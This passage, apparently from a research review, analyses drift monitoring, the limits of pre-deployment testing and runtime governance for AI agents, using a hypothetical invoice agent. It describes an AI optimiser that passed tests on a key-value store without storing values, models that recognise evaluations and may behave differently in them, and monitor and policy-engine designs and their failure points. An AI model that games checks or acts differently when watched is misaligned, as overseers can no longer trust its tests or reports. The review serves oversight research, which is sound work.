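The company can learn little from these numbers until it knows what an unchanged agent would produce. Even if the agent's habits stay the same, a sample of 40 calls will rarely match January's shares exactly. For k tools and n independent calls, chance alone produces an average divergence of roughly (k − 1) / (2n ln 2).

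| Calls observed in June | Average from chance alone | Level that chance exceeds 5% of the time | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.072 | 0.171 | 0.110 |
| 400 | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.110 |

The tripled share of emails could easily be chance with 40 calls, but almost certainly isn't with 400. With 100,000 calls, the same test would flag a rise from 5 to 5.3 per cent, which nobody at the company would care about. Statistical significance therefore can't be the only criterion for an alarm.

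The table treats January's shares as exact and every call as independent. But if one confusing invoice leads to thirty searches, the company has seen only one unusual event. Richard and colleagues warn that correlated errors of this kind can make results look more certain than they are. A safer method is to resample whole runs from January and measure how much the shares vary between samples.

### False alarms

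In the RiskGate system, Marín and Chaudhary set the alarm threshold by simulation. The software draws 5,000 samples from the baseline shares, each as large as the real monitoring window, and sets the threshold at the divergence that only a chosen fraction of them exceed. RiskGate monitors the last 300 transaction outcomes and the last 200 tool calls separately. Because running two tests makes a false alarm more likely, each test has a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, which keeps the combined rate at or below 1 per cent. For January's shares and 200 calls, the threshold would be about 0.054 bits.

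The 1 per cent false-alarm rate applies to each check, so if the company checked a fresh window every day, it could expect up to three or four false alarms a year from an unchanged agent. Marín and Chaudhary leave empirical testing of the system to later work.

A threshold also fails if the simulated comparison doesn't match the real one. The detector that Narayanan and Nagaraj designed for banks turns an agent's written reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It averages 500 approved examples into a "Golden Path" and measures the angle between this average and the average of the latest 100 runs. A common shortcut for setting the threshold is to split the approved examples into halves and see how far apart the halves are. But the noise in such a distance grows with 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the two sample sizes:

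two halves: 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008

live monitoring: 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012

An unchanged agent will therefore typically lie about 1.5 times as far from the baseline as the shortcut predicts. In a simulation, the shortcut flagged roughly 90 per cent of unchanged agents in the highest risk tier, against a target of 5 per cent. Drawing simulated samples of 500 and 100 solved the problem.

With the corrected threshold, the detector cleared all ten unchanged agents and flagged all seven drifted ones. This was an easy test, because the drifted agents' distances were 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold, and the vectors were random numbers rather than derived from real reasoning. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that the calibration assumes live work differs from the approved examples only by chance. If unusual invoices arrive in clusters, the threshold may be too low.

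Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when drift is rare. Suppose it catches every drifting window and flags 1 per cent of the others. If 100 of 100,000 windows contain drift, it raises 100 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Narayanan and Nagaraj limit the disruption from false alarms with a two-stage response. When the distance is above the threshold but no more than 1.5 times it, a person reviews a sample of the agent's recent reasoning while the agent keeps working. The bank takes the agent out of service only if the distance is greater or the first warning persists.

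### Changes that stay below the threshold

Suppose the share of emails climbs from 5 to 15 per cent by one percentage point a month. If the company compares each month with the previous one, the divergence never exceeds about 0.002 bits, and the alarm will almost never detect the trend. If it instead compares each month with a fixed January baseline, and there are 400 calls a month, the divergence would usually pass the threshold of 0.017 by the fourth month.

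However, the measured difference from a fixed baseline also includes changes that the company wanted. When the finance manager tells the agent to stop escalating half-invoices, someone has to update the baseline, and that update may include unnoticed drift along with the correction. A person therefore needs to review the examples that go into a new baseline. Narayanan and Nagaraj require reviewers to approve at least 10 per cent of them by hand.

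Some serious changes barely affect these measures. An agent that pays the wrong account uses the same tools in the same order as one that pays the right account.

### The Agent Stability Index

Rath tries to cover more kinds of change by combining twelve measures into an Agent Stability Index, or ASI. The measures form four groups:

| Group | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | similarity of outputs, similarity of reasoning, accuracy of stated confidence |
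| Tool usage | 0.25 | choice of tools, order of calls, values passed to each tool |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | rate of agreement, messages needed to hand over a task, adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | length of outputs, new kinds of error, rate of human intervention |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The index averages the three measures in each group and then weights the groups:

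ASI = 0.30 C + 0.25 T + 0.25 I + 0.20 B

If the group averages are 0.90, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.70, the index is

0.270 + 0.200 + 0.2125 + 0.140 ≈ 0.82

Rath counts drift as detectable when the score falls below 0.85, so this system has begun to drift. But it won't trigger the alarm, which requires a score below 0.75 in three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. The baseline is the first 20 interactions of the same workflow.

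Twenty interactions are very few for a baseline. If each involves one tool call and the true share of emails is 5 per cent, the baseline will contain no emails about 36 per cent of the time. Requiring three low windows may also add little protection, because if the window moves forward one interaction at a time, three consecutive windows have 48 of their 50 interactions in common.

Averaging can also hide a severe failure. The rate of human intervention, which Rath calls the ultimate indicator of drift, has a weight of 0.20 / 3, or about 0.067. If its score fell to zero while the other eleven measures stayed perfect, the index would still be 0.93. Rath does not justify the weights. Nor does he explain how to convert unbounded statistics, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the scale from 0 to 1, so two teams could calculate different scores from the same logs.

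### Rath's figures come from a simulation

Rath's figures all come from 847 simulated workflows, which imitate systems built on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and not from observing agents in use. In the simulation, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Task success was 87.3 per cent in stable systems and 50.6 per cent in drifted ones, a relative difference of 42 per cent.

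These numbers follow from how Rath programmed the simulated agents. They illustrate the harm drift might do but are not evidence that real agents drift after 73 interactions, and the small p-values in the paper do not change this. Some results are also partly circular. Rath classifies a system as drifted when its index is below 0.70, and then reports that drifted systems need more human intervention and have more conflicts between agents. But the index already includes the rates of intervention and agreement.

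Rath describes the results as simulated in the abstract and most of the text, but writes in the limitations section that "our longest observation windows span 18 months" and that the data come from financial services applications. A reader who starts with that section could reasonably think that Rath had monitored real systems for a year and a half.

Later papers have relied on the figures more heavily than simulated results justify. Marín and Chaudhary write that Rath "simulates" the workflows, but they report the 42 per cent loss and the median of 73 under the heading "Anchoring to observed data". They use these figures to support what they call an empirical claim that an agent without adaptive controls will cross a safety limit within hundreds of operations of the first observed break in its behaviour. Richard and colleagues cite Rath to support the statement that early variation in a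 run spreads to later steps and can change the outcome. That is plausible, and other work supports it, but a simulation that assumes such effects cannot confirm them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, presents the index as a way to quantify drift and uses four of its measures to describe consistency.

### A separate baseline for each goal

An agent should behave differently when its job changes, but a single baseline will wrongly flag this as drift. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the agent a separate baseline for each goal. The invoice agent might have one for paying suppliers and another for chasing late deliveries. If the agent announces a new goal, MI9 switches baselines only when the agent's behaviour also fits that goal, which makes it harder to avoid an alarm by relabelling the work.

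MI9 logs tool calls and events such as starting a plan, changing a goal or reading from memory. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how often, and in what order, these events occur in two periods. For quantities such as response time, it uses the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the values from both periods together and checks whether those from one period tend to rank higher. A new agent has no history, so MI9 uses a baseline from a similar goal or starts with cautious thresholds. A lasting deviation leads to closer monitoring or human review, depending on the agent's risk tier.

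The published test doesn't establish how well MI9's drift detection works. Gemini models wrote 1,033 artificial scenarios, produced the logs and judged the results. MI9 detected 99.81 per cent of the planted problems, but that figure covers all six parts of the framework, and drift detection is only one of them. The paper's "false positive rate" is the number of false alarms divided by the number of detections, so it doesn't show how often a well-behaved agent would set off an alarm. Wang and colleagues say the framework still needs validation in live systems.

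The evidence from real agents comes from simpler comparisons. The trading experiments compared real models with their own baseline runs, though in an invented market. Stella Laurenzo's analysis of stored Claude Code sessions comes closer to field monitoring because it found a shift in tool use during real work. But an analysis of stored sessions cannot show how soon a live monitor would have flagged the shift, or how often it would have flagged an agent that had not changed.

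### Has the agent adapted or drifted?

Even a perfect change detector wouldn't show whether a change was good. Richard and colleagues describe a command system that reorders its priorities during an operation. The system may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misunderstood the commander's intent, and the new list of priorities looks the same in both cases.

The distinction also matters in law. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines where expected adaptation ends and "substantial modification" begins under the EU AI Act. It concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace how their behaviour has drifted.

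Testers can sometimes trace a change by repeating a task and varying only the memory contents. Richard and colleagues note that attributing the change to a particular stored item also requires a record of where that item came from, which few deployed systems keep. Finding the cause does not settle whether the change was wanted, because the stored item might be the finance manager's correction or the agent's own misunderstanding.

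To judge the change, the company needs a standard other than the agent's past behaviour. For agents that operate software through its screens, *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) compares each run with a map of the screens and transitions that the task requires, and counts every step outside the map as a deviation. If the map is correct, this method can find errors on an agent's first day. It measures deviations within a single run, but testers could track their rate over several months to look for drift.

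### When two runs leave the same record

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, argue that in some cases no monitor can judge an agent correctly from its records alone. Let σ be the complete record of a run, meaning every input, internal state, output and log that the system can read. Let E be the world outside, and let δ measure how far the goal that the system is in fact serving lies from the one its principal set. The argument makes two assumptions. First, there are two possible runs with the same record but different verdicts:

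δ(σ, E) = 0 and δ(σ, E′) > 0

Second, the monitor reads only σ, so it has to give the same answer for both runs and is wrong about one of them. Adding monitors or using a more capable one does not help, because they would read the same record.

In their example, a coding agent has to update service A and reaches it through an alias, a second name that the network translates into an address. The alias could lead to service A or service B, and the agent would receive identical responses either way. The invoice agent could face the same problem with a bank account. If the look-up tool returns an account number and the bank accepts the payment, the log looks the same whether the account belongs to the supplier or to a fraudster.

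Li and colleagues use the word "drift" for intent divergence, because they compare the agent with its principal's goal instead of its earlier behaviour. Their result means that comparing January's logs with June's, though still possible, cannot always show whether the agent did what its principal wanted.

The first assumption does not hold for every task, and Li and colleagues say it has to be established for each deployment. It fails for the company's 2 per cent rule, because the record contains both the invoice and order amounts, and a short program can compare them. It holds for the bank account until the company gets reliable information about who owns it. In general, a record σ and additional information Z are enough for a correct verdict exactly when all possible runs that share both σ and Z have the same verdict.

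Whether the ambiguity remains depends on which runs count as possible. If the company confirms the account with the bank, the ambiguity disappears, unless the company considers a world in which someone has corrupted the bank's records. Each new check raises a similar doubt about its source. In practice, the company has to decide which sources to trust, and it can't derive that decision from the proof.

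The second assumption is easier to avoid, since a monitor with access to the bank's confirmation service no longer relies only on the agent's record. The proof also does not show that the outside information must come from a person, because a person reading the same log would be just as unable to identify the account's owner as a program would. Li and colleagues call human judgement an "ineliminable" requirement, but they base this on a separate argument that only people and institutions have the authority to set and revise an agent's purposes.

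### Which guarantees survive?

The proof rules out a monitor that is right about every possible run, but not one with a known error rate. Li and colleagues accept that reference labels, careful sampling and assumptions about the distribution of cases can support useful statistical guarantees. A calibrated false-alarm rate also remains valid as long as ordinary variation in live work resembles the variation in the baseline.

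Suppose the company picks 300 of June's payments at random and phones each supplier to confirm the account. If all 300 are correct, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 1 per cent of June's payments went to a wrong account. This bound also covers the unchecked payments, although it doesn't identify which might be wrong. It applies only to June, so if fraudsters change their methods in July, the company needs a new sample.

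Sampling soon becomes impractical for rare and costly mistakes. To lower the bound to 0.01 per cent, the company would need about 30,000 correct payments in a row. At 500 invoices a month, that would take five years, and the agent and its surroundings would almost certainly change in that time.

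## Why can specification and testing before execution not guarantee conduct?

Phoning suppliers in June uncovers only payments that have already gone wrong. The furniture company would rather know before the agent starts that it will act as the company wants. Specifications and tests can give good reasons to expect this, but a guarantee has to cover every situation the agent will meet. For that, the company needs a complete specification, a true model of the agent's surroundings, and an agent that doesn't change after it is checked. If any of these is missing, the agent may still behave well, but the checks don't prove that it will.

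### From passing a check to acceptable conduct

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, analyse this problem for software that coding agents write. They use I for what the responsible people want, R for the requirements somebody has recorded, W for the real world, and M for the model of the world that the check assumes. A developer or an agent revises a program P until an evaluator E, such as a set of tests, accepts it:

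E(P, R, M) = pass

The same letters work if P is the agent itself. Getting from a pass to acceptable conduct takes four premises:

1. P meets R in every situation that M includes.
2. M includes every situation that can arise in W.
3. The principal would accept anything that R permits.
4. The P in use is the P that passed.

The evaluator can support only the first premise, and tests often support it poorly. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, in which 7.8 per cent of the patches counted as correct failed the developers' own tests. A formal proof can remove this weakness, and engineers have produced such proofs for real systems, including the operating-system kernel seL4. But a proof takes R and M as given, so it cannot support the other three premises.

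Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a key-value store, a program that keeps values and returns them on request. An AI optimiser made one about six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test without storing the values. Because the benchmark's values were predictable, it kept only a seed and regenerated the values from it. Nobody had written down that a store must keep whatever its clients give it. Krentsel and colleagues call this difference between I and R a requirement gap. The tests also used predictable values, while real clients send arbitrary ones, and this difference between W and M is a model gap.

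### Intent that nobody has written down

People can often judge a particular action more easily than they can state the rule behind it. The finance manager would have refused to pay for the missing timber, but never thought to write "check that it arrived". People also learn what they want by watching a system work. In one example from Krentsel and colleagues, an agent processes its first four-figure refund, and only then does somebody realise that large refunds need human approval.

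If the company asked the manager to judge every possible case in advance instead of writing rules, it would need a complete model of the world to list the cases. Training a second model to predict the manager's verdicts would not guarantee the right verdict on a new case, because two predictors can agree on every past case and still disagree on the next one. The economic theory of incomplete contracts similarly holds that no contract can specify every relevant contingency. Chen and colleagues list complete specification as one of four assumptions of conventional security that agents break. The other three are that checks before release can rule out unsafe behaviour, that failure is exceptional, and that authority passes cleanly from one party to another.

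Krentsel and colleagues count the requirement gap as closed only if R permits exactly what the responsible people would accept. A guarantee against harm requires less, because R may be stricter than I. For example, an agent that makes no payments cannot pay the wrong account. But strictness stops helping when the principal also wants something done, as the company does when it wants its suppliers paid.

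### Conditions that nobody lists

A scheduled payment settles an invoice only if the account belongs to the supplier, the bank accepts the currency, nobody has already paid the same invoice under another number, and no court has frozen the supplier's assets. This list is incomplete, and many of the conditions have their own exceptions. The computer scientist John McCarthy used the term "qualification problem" for the difficulty of stating every condition for an intended outcome.

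Reasoning within M can't show whether M omits something important, because that depends on the world outside M. If the company adds frozen assets to its model, the same problem remains, because the larger model may also omit something important. Testing in the real world avoids this problem only for conditions that occur during the test, and the company can't realistically make its bank fail to test that case.

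Both gaps can close when the task is small enough. An 8-bit adder takes two numbers from 0 to 255 and must return (x + y) mod 256. There are 65,536 possible pairs, and the formula is the whole requirement. Krentsel and colleagues accept that a proof settles this property, although timing, power consumption and heat would each need a further model. The gaps also close for checking a mathematical proof within a fixed formal system. They partly close for improving an existing program, because the old version shows what the new one should do, at least on the inputs somebody tries.

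Comparing two amounts under the company's 2 per cent rule is almost as simple as the adder, but the gaps reappear when the company asks whether paying the invoice was right.

### Acceptance can expire

A program can be correct when it passes its tests and still fail later, even if nobody edits it. Krentsel and colleagues describe a program that runs correctly until a driver update leaves it too little memory. An agent itself can also change, when its provider replaces the model or when the agent's memory fills up. Bensalem and colleagues propose agent contracts with stated probabilities, and say that developers must re-estimate those probabilities from new runs after any model update.

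*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) argues that most changes in an agent's behaviour come from outside the team that owns it, but gives no count to support this.

There is little research on this problem. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and related systems. Of these, 105 focused mainly on behaviour and only 14 on whether a system's validity lasts over time. A single reviewer screened the papers, and the counts do not measure the papers' quality.

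A company could largely satisfy the fourth premise by running an open-weight model on its own servers, fixing the scaffold and switching off long-term memory. The agent would then stay the same, but the conditions it was tested for could still change, as they did with the finance director's new rule on second signatures.

### What clean tests can show

If no proof is available, the company can run many tests and estimate the risk that remains. Suppose the agent fails on a randomly chosen test with probability p. The chance that n independent tests all pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the largest p for which this chance is still at least 5 per cent:

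p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

This is where the bound used earlier for clean runs comes from. With 3,000 clean tests, it is 0.1 per cent.

The bound applies only to work from the same source as the tests. Let T(x) be the probability of item x in testing and D(x) its probability in deployment. The total variation distance between them is

d = ½ Σₓ |D(x) − T(x)|

It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event. Failure is one such event, so moving from tests to deployment can raise its probability by at most d:

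failure rate in deployment ≤ 3/n + d

With 3,000 clean tests and d = 0.05, the bound is 0.001 + 0.05, or 5.1 per cent. Further tests barely lower it:

| Clean tests | Bound if d = 0 | Bound if d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5.01% |

These figures assume that the tests are independent, that testers notice every failure, and that the agent treats a given item in deployment as it did in testing. If an update changes the outcome in 2 per cent of cases, the bound rises by up to 2 percentage points.

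The actual failure rate may be far below the bound, because the bound covers the worst case, in which the agent fails on all the extra work of the kinds the tests underrepresented. When foreign invoices rose from 5 to 30 per cent of the furniture company's total, d was 0.25, but the error rate rose by only 2.25 percentage points.

The company can do much better if it knows which kinds of work may become more common. Suppose it runs 1,500 tests on euro invoices and 1,500 on foreign ones, and all of them pass. It can then be 95 per cent confident that the failure rates for both kinds are at most about 0.25 per cent, so the overall rate is no higher than that for any mix of the two. This doesn't cover a kind of invoice that was missing from the tests. If such invoices later make up 5 per cent of the total, d is at least 0.05, and the agent might fail on every one. The company cannot calculate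 d in advance because it hasn't yet seen D.

### Can the model tell that it is in a test?

Any difference between tests and real work matters more if the agent can detect it and changes its behaviour. Suppose an agent recognises 90 per cent of its tests and never fails those, but fails 1 per cent of the time when it doesn't suspect a test. Its measured failure rate will be 0.1 per cent. If it never suspects a test during real work, its failure rate there will be 1 per cent, ten times the measured rate.

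Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test. To measure it, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked which were which. They report the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, with ties counting half. It ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

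The mix of transcripts explains some of this. About 76 per cent of the evaluations were chats rather than agent runs, compared with 56 per cent of the real transcripts. Guessing "test" for every chat would therefore score about 0.60, but the models scored considerably higher.

These scores also set a minimum for d, because no judge can separate two sources more sharply than the sources differ. For an AUROC of A,

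A ≤ ½ + d − d²/2

so a score of 0.89 requires d to be at least 0.53. For this collection, the bound 3/n + d would therefore stay above 50 per cent however many tests the agent passed. But the collection compares public benchmarks with the chats and coding sessions of many different users. A company that tests its agent on copies of its own past invoices should have a much smaller d.

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and *EvalDetectBench* measures only recognition. The best evidence that recognition affects behaviour comes from experiments that directly alter a model's awareness of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several. In some, researchers changed the model's internal activations, and in others they inserted or removed remarks about testing in its written reasoning. Safety-relevant behaviour changed,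 but the size and direction of the change varied between models.

The evidence from ordinary evaluations is weaker. In *SayDo* (2026), models control robots in simulation. Their reasoning on hazardous tasks suggests that they suspected a test in 19 per cent of single-turn episodes and 6 per cent of longer ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of the episodes with suspicion, acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it voiced suspicion and 39 per cent of the others. This is only a correlation, since an obviously dangerous scene might prompt both suspicion and caution. *SayDo* finds that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the right answer in a test, but poured after deciding that it was probably expected to do so anyway.

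Even if suspicion caused the whole difference, the effect on the measured rate could be modest. With suspicion in a fifth of test episodes and none in real use, the test would report

0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 39% = 36%

where the true rate was 39 per cent. The error could be much larger for a model that recognised nearly every test.

Counting how often models write that they are being tested gives only a lower bound on how often they notice. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. Li and colleagues cite a finding that models which don't write out their reasoning mention it less than 1 per cent of the time, but don't obviously act as though they were unaware. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cautions that "evaluation awareness" may cover several partly related phenomena, in which case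 a low score on one measure is weak evidence about the others.

*The Evaluation Differential* cites OpenAI work in which training against scheming made models take fewer covert actions but also made them more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore exist only in tests.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real system as part of a test. Krentsel and colleagues note that in three of 141,006 reviewed evaluation runs, Claude models reached real companies' systems and treated them as part of the exercise.

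### What 500 steps do to a small error rate

If an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious failure at each step, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in 500 steps is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

If the agent drifts, so that the chance per step rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, the average is 0.3 per cent and the result is about

1 − e^(−500 × 0.003) ≈ 78%

Both figures depend heavily on the assumption that steps fail independently. With a constant failure rate of 0.1 per cent per step, the share of runs that fail could be anywhere from 0.1 per cent, if the same few runs contain all the failures, to 50 per cent, if no run contains more than one.

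Short tests are poor at detecting a rising failure rate. Over the first 50 steps, the steady agent fails in 4.9 per cent of runs and the worsening agent in 5.8 per cent. A tester would need roughly 9,000 short runs of each agent to have an 80 per cent chance of telling them apart.

Testing complete runs is better because it requires no assumption about how failures within a run are related. If 300 independent runs of 500 steps contain no failure, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of such runs fail. But this takes 150,000 steps, and the result doesn't extend to runs of 5,000 steps.

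### Does undecidability settle the question?

Some arguments against advance guarantees appeal to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of a program's behavior rather than its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof can use the furniture company's rule. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program ever pays an unmatched invoice. For any program Q that makes no payments, we could write a new program that runs Q and then pays an unmatched invoice. The new program breaks the rule exactly when Q finishes. No such checker can exist, because we could use it to determine whether Q finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

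Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but it does not rule out an answer about one particular agent, which is what a company needs. The proof for seL4 shows that such an answer is possible even for a substantial piece of software. Engineers can also write a program so that the property is easy to prove, or use a checker that rejects everything it cannot prove safe. Rice's theorem allows such a checker because it will also reject some safe programs.

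The theorem also assumes that programs can use unlimited memory. But an agent with a fixed context window and a limit on its steps has a finite number of possible runs if the systems around it are also finite. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a context of only 1,000 tokens can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ values. Nobody could check them all, but the obstacle is the amount of computation required, which better methods or a simpler design may reduce.

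The theorem applies most directly to agents that write and execute their own programs. No filter can admit every safe program and block every unsafe one if the programs can have unlimited length and running time. With a time limit, a filter could in principle simulate each program before allowing it, but the simulation may take as much computation as running the program and would need to model everything the program interacts with.

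Undecidability therefore only weakly supports the general claim that specification and testing before execution cannot guarantee conduct. Even a perfect checker would have approved the payment for missing timber, because it met every requirement anyone had given the checker.

### Guarantees that do hold in advance

Supporters of formal methods can accept the two gaps and still promise substantial assurance. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a family of approaches called Guaranteed Safe AI, which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

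A guarantee "relative to the world model" is still subject to the model gap, but the model doesn't have to be exact. If it includes every situation that can occur, along with many that can't, a proof over the model still applies to the real world. The specification can likewise be stricter than the principal's wishes. Engineers then only need a model that includes enough situations and a specification that forbids enough behavior, which is much easier than describing the world and human intent precisely.

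A limit on permitted actions is the simplest example. Suppose all the invoice agent's payments pass through a small service that refuses any payment that would take the day's total above €20,000. The service never reads email, so the limit holds whatever text reaches the agent. It also holds if the provider replaces the model, the agent drifts, or the agent behaves differently when tested. The distance d doesn't matter, because the limit doesn't depend on the agent behaving as it did in testing.

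In AgenticOS, the operating system that Zhao and colleagues propose, the agent's environment contains only the functions that its manifest declares. If the manifest doesn't mention network access, the agent has no network function to call. Zhao and colleagues allow for an untrustworthy agent, but they assume that the isolation hardware, the small trusted kernel and the cryptography work, and that the manifest and the company's policies come from a trusted source. AgenticOS is a design, so its security argument depends on these assumptions.

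Rules about the order of events can also be enforced. Bensalem and colleagues describe Agent-C, which translates such rules into logic and uses a solver to enforce them while the model produces its output. It achieved perfect conformance on retail and airline benchmarks. A rule such as "validate a result before using it" can therefore be enforced, provided that someone has written it down and the validation checks the right thing.

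For the furniture company, the possible guarantees look like this:

| What the company wants | Can it guarantee this in advance? | What the guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|
| At most €20,000 leaves the account in a day | Yes, whatever the agent does | Every payment passes through the limiting service, whose code and records are correct |
| The agent uses only its five tools | Yes | The isolation works, and nobody can add or alter a tool unnoticed |
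| No payment before a delivery note is on file | Yes | For the order of events, only that the software enforces it; for real deliveries, that the notes are true |
| Each payment goes to the right supplier | Only relative to a register of accounts | The register is correct and up to date |
| Emails to suppliers are tactful | No, but it can estimate a rate | Later emails resemble the sample, and people agree on what is tactful |

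The first two guarantees depend on software and hardware that the company can inspect. Guarantees lower in the table depend increasingly on assumptions about suppliers, paperwork and human judgement.

### Contracts for behaviour that varies

Where an absolute limit isn't possible, a company can write a contract that promises certain conduct under certain conditions. Song divides a behaviour contract for an agent into five parts: the preconditions, the inputs it covers, the acceptable outcomes, a procedure for judging a run, and limits on things such as time, cost and tool calls. Under one useful clause, missing evidence doesn't count as a negative answer. If the search for a supplier's dispute record fails, the invoice agent must stop or ask a person rather than assume there is no dispute. Some gaps in the world model then cause delays instead of wrong payments.

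Song offers no proofs and relies on repeated tests of each scenario. For safety rules, every trial must succeed before release. Even after ten trials of one scenario with no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 26 per cent. Song's worked examples illustrate the method and are not a controlled test of it on a named model.

Bensalem and colleagues attach probabilities to their contracts. If an assumption A holds, the contract promises a property Γ with probability p. They divide safety into three layers, which cover the plan, the operating conditions and the physical execution. If the layers keep their promises with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

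probability that all three hold ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each of the three layers is 99 per cent reliable, the system is safe at least 97 per cent of the time. This holds even if the layers' failures are not independent, because the chance that at least one layer fails is at most 3 per cent.

The probabilities are difficult to find because each step of an agent depends on earlier steps, so standard methods that treat steps as independent samples don't apply. Bensalem and colleagues list alternatives that tolerate some dependence, but none yet covers contracts for several layers in runs of varying length. The guarantees also no longer hold outside the certified operating conditions.

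### What a wider envelope costs

As an agent's job grows, it needs more promises, and the combined guarantee weakens. For m contracts, the same reasoning gives

probability that all hold ≥ 1 − Σᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

If ten contracts each hold with 99 per cent probability, the guaranteed probability that all of them hold is 90 per cent, and with a hundred contracts it falls to zero. The contracts might still all hold most of the time, but proving that would require knowing how their failures are related.

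More of the assumptions will also fail in small ways. Bensalem and colleagues suggest contracts that weaken in proportion to how far an assumption is broken, so that a slightly poorer sensor reduces safety only a little. This requires measuring how far the actual behaviour is from the permitted behaviour. Engineers have good measures of this distance for speed and position, but not for the meaning of a plan or an email.

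Hard limits can still be enforced when the envelope widens, but they either block useful work or protect less. If the invoice agent only pays registered suppliers, the company can fix its recipients and keep the daily limit at €20,000. If the agent has to look after suppliers in general, it must write to companies that aren't on any list, and it may need to place orders worth €200,000. The company can prove just as rigorously that the agent stays within the higher limit, but it could now lose up to ten times as much in a day.

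Steps that are each permitted can also add up to a breach, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. If an agent may read the company's contracts and email its suppliers, it can reveal one timber merchant's prices to another with the same tool call it uses to send a reminder. A program that prevents this has to detect what the email's text reveals.

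## What can be assured while the system runs?

A program can protect the timber merchant's prices without reading the agent's emails, as long as it records what the agent has read. Once the agent has opened one supplier's contract, the program blocks emails to every other supplier for the rest of the run. It will also block some harmless reminders, because it doesn't check what the emails reveal.

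In runtime assurance, software outside the agent records each step and compares the next proposed action with a stated rule. It then lets the action through, stops it or asks a person. When the agent, its tools or its job changes, somebody tests the agent again and renews its approval. All of this depends on rules that a program can apply partway through a run.

### Policies on paths

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give such rules a general form, which they call policies on paths. A policy is a function with four inputs:

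π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity and the details the organisation has registered about it, such as its purpose and owner. P is the path of every step the agent has taken so far, and s* is the action it proposes next. Σ is a record the organisation keeps across all its agents, such as which agent has opened which confidential files. The output is the probability that s* would break the policy. The same inputs must give the same output so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

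Ordinary access permissions are a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. A system prompt makes a forbidden action less likely but doesn't prevent it, so it isn't a policy in this sense.

Suppose the furniture company labels its documents for sensitivity from 0 to 5, with order confirmations at 1 and price contracts at 4. One of the paper's example policies scores any message to an outsider by dividing the highest label the agent has read by the maximum label. If the agent has read only an order confirmation, an email to a sawmill scores 1/5 = 0.2. If it has also read the timber merchant's contract, the same email scores 4/5 = 0.8. If the company blocks everything above 0.5, it would allow the first email and block the second, even though the agent has permission both to read contracts and to write to sawmills.

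The shared record Σ matters when two agents divide the work. If a purchasing agent reads the contract and passes a summary to the invoice agent, the invoice agent's own path doesn't include the contract. Kaptein and colleagues say at least the sensitivity label should carry over, but leave open how much else should.

The software that applies the policies, which they call a policy engine, combines their scores into one:

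v = 1 − Πⱼ (1 − πⱼ)

The paper describes v as the probability that the action breaks at least one policy, which is correct only if the violations are independent. If two policies each give 0.5 for the same contract, the combined score is 0.75, even if the action would always break both or neither and the true risk is 0.5. Twenty policies at 0.05 each give 0.64, so the engine could block an action that no single policy scores above 0.05. The paper first says that the score "does not grow artificially" with the number of policies, but later lists this growth among its open problems.

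Depending on the score, the engine lets the action pass, ends the task, or pauses it to add a hint to the context or get a person's approval. The organisation sets a limit on expected violations across all its agents and tries to get the most useful work done within that limit. Useful work has to count because an engine judged only on violations could meet any limit by blocking every action.

However, only the score at a task's last step counts towards the limit in the paper. Under the email policy above, if the agent sent a message that scored 0.4 and then finished with a search, which scores 0, the message would not count. Adding up the scores of all the actions the engine allowed would be safer. If the scores are accurate, that sum is an upper bound on the chance of at least one violation.

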